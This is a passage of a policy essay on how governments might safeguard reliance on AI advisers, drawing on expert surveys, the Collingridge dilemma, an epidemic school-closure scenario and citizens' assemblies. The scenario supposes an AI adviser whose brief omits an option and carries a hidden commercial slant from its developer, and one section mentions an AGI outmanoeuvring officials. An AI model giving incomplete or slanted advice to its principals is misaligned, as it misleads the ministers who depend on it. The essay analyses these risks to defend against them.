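By these estimates, mitigations would remove well over half of the risk from competition but only about two-fifths of the risk from concentrated power. One expert explained that the organisations building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position. The percentages are experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey also deliberately did not specify the mitigations, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

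Experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to deference, only 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when everyone named their top concerns. The severity scale, which looks at sudden disasters over five years, may be a poor measure of deference. Over 15 years, a government could lose the habit of judging for itself without any event that an expert would call a catastrophe.

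Surveys like these can show where informed people agree and which proposals meet resistance. They cannot show that a safeguard works, because experts may favour audits only by analogy with finance or aviation. The results also depend on who answers and which proposals the researchers list. None of these surveys included a question about whether ministers should write down their own options before consulting an AI, so they provide no evidence of whether respondents would support that idea.

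Experts also distinguish between what they want and what they expect. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European specialists in mid-2024. Of those who answered, 86 per cent considered strong global institutions for AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28 per cent considered them likely. Severe limits on ever larger models seemed desirable to 48 per cent and likely to 9 per cent. In the second round, 80 per cent opposed continued reliance on self-regulation by industry. Asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changed, the specialists ranked money and staff for enforcement first, ahead of the law's technical design. The panel was small and included almost nobody from industry, so its answers are not conclusive, but Australia's Robodebt scheme also suggests that enforcement matters, since it continued for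 years after lawyers had warned that it was unlawful.

### The timing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct.

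A ministry adopting an AI adviser faces this dilemma on a small scale. It could easily cancel the contract in the first month, when it has no evidence of slanted advice. After five years it may have that evidence but no staff who can replace the AI. Collingridge's advice would favour short contracts and keeping the old budget team until the ministry has tested what it would lose without them.

Legislation adds to the delay. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared the following year, while legislators were still negotiating. The Act's main rules for high-risk uses such as employment will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Yet one expert told Ojanen and colleagues that many people had thought even this law was rushed and premature.

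Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for starting with transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this sequence would take too long, because he also expected powerful AI within one or two years. His later plan, from November 2026, would let the government block unsafe models, which partly answers the objection.

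A legislature could shorten the delay by passing a rule now that takes effect only when something measurable happens. For example, once AI drafts more than half of the papers that go to cabinet, ministers would have to obtain a forecast from people working without AI. This avoids restricting a system while it is harmless, but a government could dispute the count or keep AI's share just below half.

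The dilemma is less serious for rules based on values. A respondent in the European study argued that regulation sets out what a society expects and that technology must adapt to it. Parliament can decide that only a judge may pass sentence without forecasting AI's abilities, but it needs such forecasts to set a cap on computing power or design a test for hidden slant.

### Act first, adapt, or use the AI

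People who want to act before AGI arrives think the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma would be unacceptable. If an AGI could outmanoeuvre the officials trying to limit it, or make them unnecessary, a government might never get another chance to impose limits. This reasoning underlies Aguirre's caps and supports Lazar and Pascal's view that democracies should decide whether they want AGI at all. The argument is strong if AGI would quickly give someone decisive power, but much weaker if institutions would absorb it slowly.

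In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so set the pace of its effects. They place their view on a chart between two others. The first group expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and includes critics of the industry who want above all to slow AI down. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and limits AI to protect them.

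Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they would ask how to make testing faster, rather than assume that AI will remove the delay or merely note that it exists. Since they expect capable models to remain widely available, they want many defences besides making AI itself safe, and consider resilience the most neglected of these. For a ministry, resilience would include the staff and fallback procedures that the safeguards compared above mostly lack.

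Evidence from governments partly supports them. The tax department that ignored correct fraud warnings had a capable model but no process for using it. But advice may spread faster than other uses of AI, because a minister can start reading an AI's briefs without reorganising anything. The United Arab Emirates approved a Cabinet AI Advisor about five months after announcing its programme. Kapoor and colleagues also report a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most policy advice is open-ended, so an AI that excels at mathematics may still give mediocre advice on pensions, and ministers may trust that advice because of its success in mathematics.

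William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put more weight on using AI to improve decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, so leaders would face many hard-to-reverse choices in quick succession. To decide well, they might then need AI that helps people forecast, check claims and negotiate. But some of the choices will come before better AI is available, so MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that people can leave everything to it.

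If major decisions come as fast as predicted, refusing AI's help would do serious harm. A cabinet that faced ten times as many major decisions would have a tenth of the time for each, and governments' current methods of human review would collapse. But the more AI's help improves, the more influence it gains. A cabinet could limit this influence by using AI mainly to test ministers' own thinking. Before asking what to do, it could ask for the best evidence against a plan, or for options that its staff had missed. Ministers would still depend on the AI's honesty, but they would have their own view to compare with its answers.

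All of these positions are compatible with ministries keeping skilled staff and testing the AI adviser for bias. They differ mainly on whether these safeguards would be enough if nobody slowed AI development.

### Closing schools in an epidemic

Suppose a new disease is spreading and infections double every five days. A cabinet asks a general AI whether to close the schools. The AI recommends closing all of them for eight weeks and forecasts 3,000 fewer deaths. Its brief also covers a four-week closure and keeping every school open, but it leaves out the option of closing only secondary schools. Its forecast assumes that children spread the disease as easily as adults, and nobody yet knows whether that is true. The AI's developer also sells software for teaching at home.

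Ministers already know that the brief comes from an AI, so they would learn nothing from a label saying so. A notice about the teaching software would be more useful because it would give them a reason to check the eight weeks. The experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that this notice may not help much if ministers already want to close the schools. If the government then uses a chatbot to persuade parents, disclosing the chatbot's purpose will probably make it less persuasive, even if closing the schools is right.

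Accountability works too slowly to change the first decision. A parliamentary inquiry might take a year, but knowing that one will come gives the chief medical adviser a reason to record who chose the assumption about children. That record could improve the decision in a second wave. Nobody would have time to audit the AI during the crisis, but an auditor could have caught its commercial slant before the epidemic by testing it on the same outbreak scenario twice, once in a country where the developer's software was on sale and once where it was not.

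Human review has a measurable cost here. If the cabinet waits *t* days, then:

infections at closure = infections today × 2^(*t*/5)

Closing the schools one day later means about 15 per cent more infections at the time of closure, and closing them three days later means about 52 per cent more. In one day, two epidemiologists could make a rough forecast before reading the AI's, and they would probably question the assumption about children. A full review of the options might take three days.

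A rule that only the cabinet may close schools changes nothing, because the cabinet already makes that decision. Reserving the earlier work for people would help more. Officials who wrote their own list of options would probably include closing only secondary schools, because young children need someone at home. Ministers could also decide before the epidemic how much lost schooling they would accept to prevent a death. Any decision on closures implies such a number, even though ministers would hate to write it down.

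Limits on the AI itself have mixed effects. An advice-only rule would stop it from mistakenly sending closure notices to every school, but the rule would not affect what the cabinet decides. Two more models from other developers would probably not share the interest in teaching software, so their forecasts might expose it. But they could easily share the mistake about children if all three models were trained on the same early studies. A cap on computing power adopted that week would not affect a model already in use, and one adopted years earlier might have left the cabinet with a worse forecaster.

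The cabinet could act quickly and still review its decision by closing the schools immediately for two weeks, with an order that lapses unless ministers renew it after seeing the independent forecast and the full list of options. Infections would not grow unchecked during the review, and if the closure was a mistake, pupils would lose two weeks of lessons instead of eight. People who had not worked on the AI's first brief would have to prepare the case for renewal, or the cabinet might extend the closure out of habit. This approach suits decisions that a government can cancel, so it would not work for a missile launch.

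### Safeguards that need or obstruct each other

The cabinet's epidemiologists are the most important part of this arrangement. If the health agency had dismissed them because the AI forecast better, nobody could provide the independent forecast, and ministers would have no forecasts if parliament suspended the AI. Review and accountability therefore both depend on resilience. Accountability also needs records, and someone needs the power to check that any disclosure of the developer's interests is complete.

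Holding officials to account works badly if developers can shift all the blame onto them. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants those best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. In the epidemic, the developer would be responsible for a hidden commercial slant, and the health ministry for failing to ask about secondary schools.

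Some safeguards conflict with each other. Consulting three suppliers means sending confidential plans to three companies. Expensive audits may drive small developers out of the market and leave a government with fewer suppliers to compare. Keeping a fixed copy of a model stops the developer from secretly changing its advice, but also from correcting its errors. A model fixed before the epidemic would have no information about the new disease until officials supplied it. A ministry could run a fixed copy alongside the updated one and investigate when their recommendations differ.

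### Who should choose the mix

Ministers have an interest in weak limits on their own use of AI, and developers have an interest in weak limits on their products. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and deliberate, is one way to involve those affected by the decisions.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The participants called AI a "good servant, bad master", did not want it making decisions in their place, and asked for limits on what it could decide autonomously. But they did not specify in any of their 20 proposals which decisions to reserve for people. The proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and public education, so the participants mostly chose awareness and accountability.

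Whoever convenes an assembly can influence it. The Swiss assembly met at a university research centre, and one of the centre's professors introduced the subject. The assembly recommended secure funding for AI research and named that university as an example. Participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, and they might well have wanted to fund research anyway, but an outsider cannot tell how much the setting affected the recommendation. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a similar event held by a company, with 503 people in India and the United States. Its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, so participants had little room to answer that some tasks should have no agent at all.

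Participants also differ from the public. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days. These volunteers had more education than the other respondents, though the organisers partly corrected this when selecting the 40. By the end, participants viewed AI more favourably on average. A control group would help show whether the deliberation caused such a change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American exercise in October 2025 that compared 202 participants with 273 people in a control group.

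A larger survey found a similar wish to keep control. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries, two-thirds of them under 35. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent wanted one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. 65.8 per cent said an AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it would decide more accurately. For decisions about spending local taxes, however, 47.8 per cent wanted help from an AI and 28.0 per cent from a person.

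Most of these people would deny an AI formal authority, yet many would welcome its help because they want good advice, and that help is how it gains influence. A government could therefore follow public opinion exactly and still have ministers who approve whatever the AI recommends. An assembly on this subject would need to hear about the options an AI might omit and the skills people might lose, as well as about machines that make final decisions.

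So far, assemblies have had little power. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after discussions that included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work, without binding it to adopt any of them. In June, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The specialists in Ojanen and colleagues' study thought new forms of citizen participation were desirable but less likely to happen, and ranked participation last when they had to set priorities.

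Landemore and Tang would go much further, with an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Rival powers could both trust it as a witness, but it would have to rely on technical inspectors to learn whether anyone was cheating, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to obey it. A national assembly would have the more manageable task of deciding which choices to reserve for people and how much delay or expense to accept in return, while specialists test whether each safeguard works and parliament writes the law. Parliament could promise in advance to vote on every recommendation.

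An assembly discussing AI's influence would also need protection from it. The Swiss participants deliberated without using AI. If they had relied on an AI to summarise the evidence, they could have missed whatever it left out, just as a minister could.
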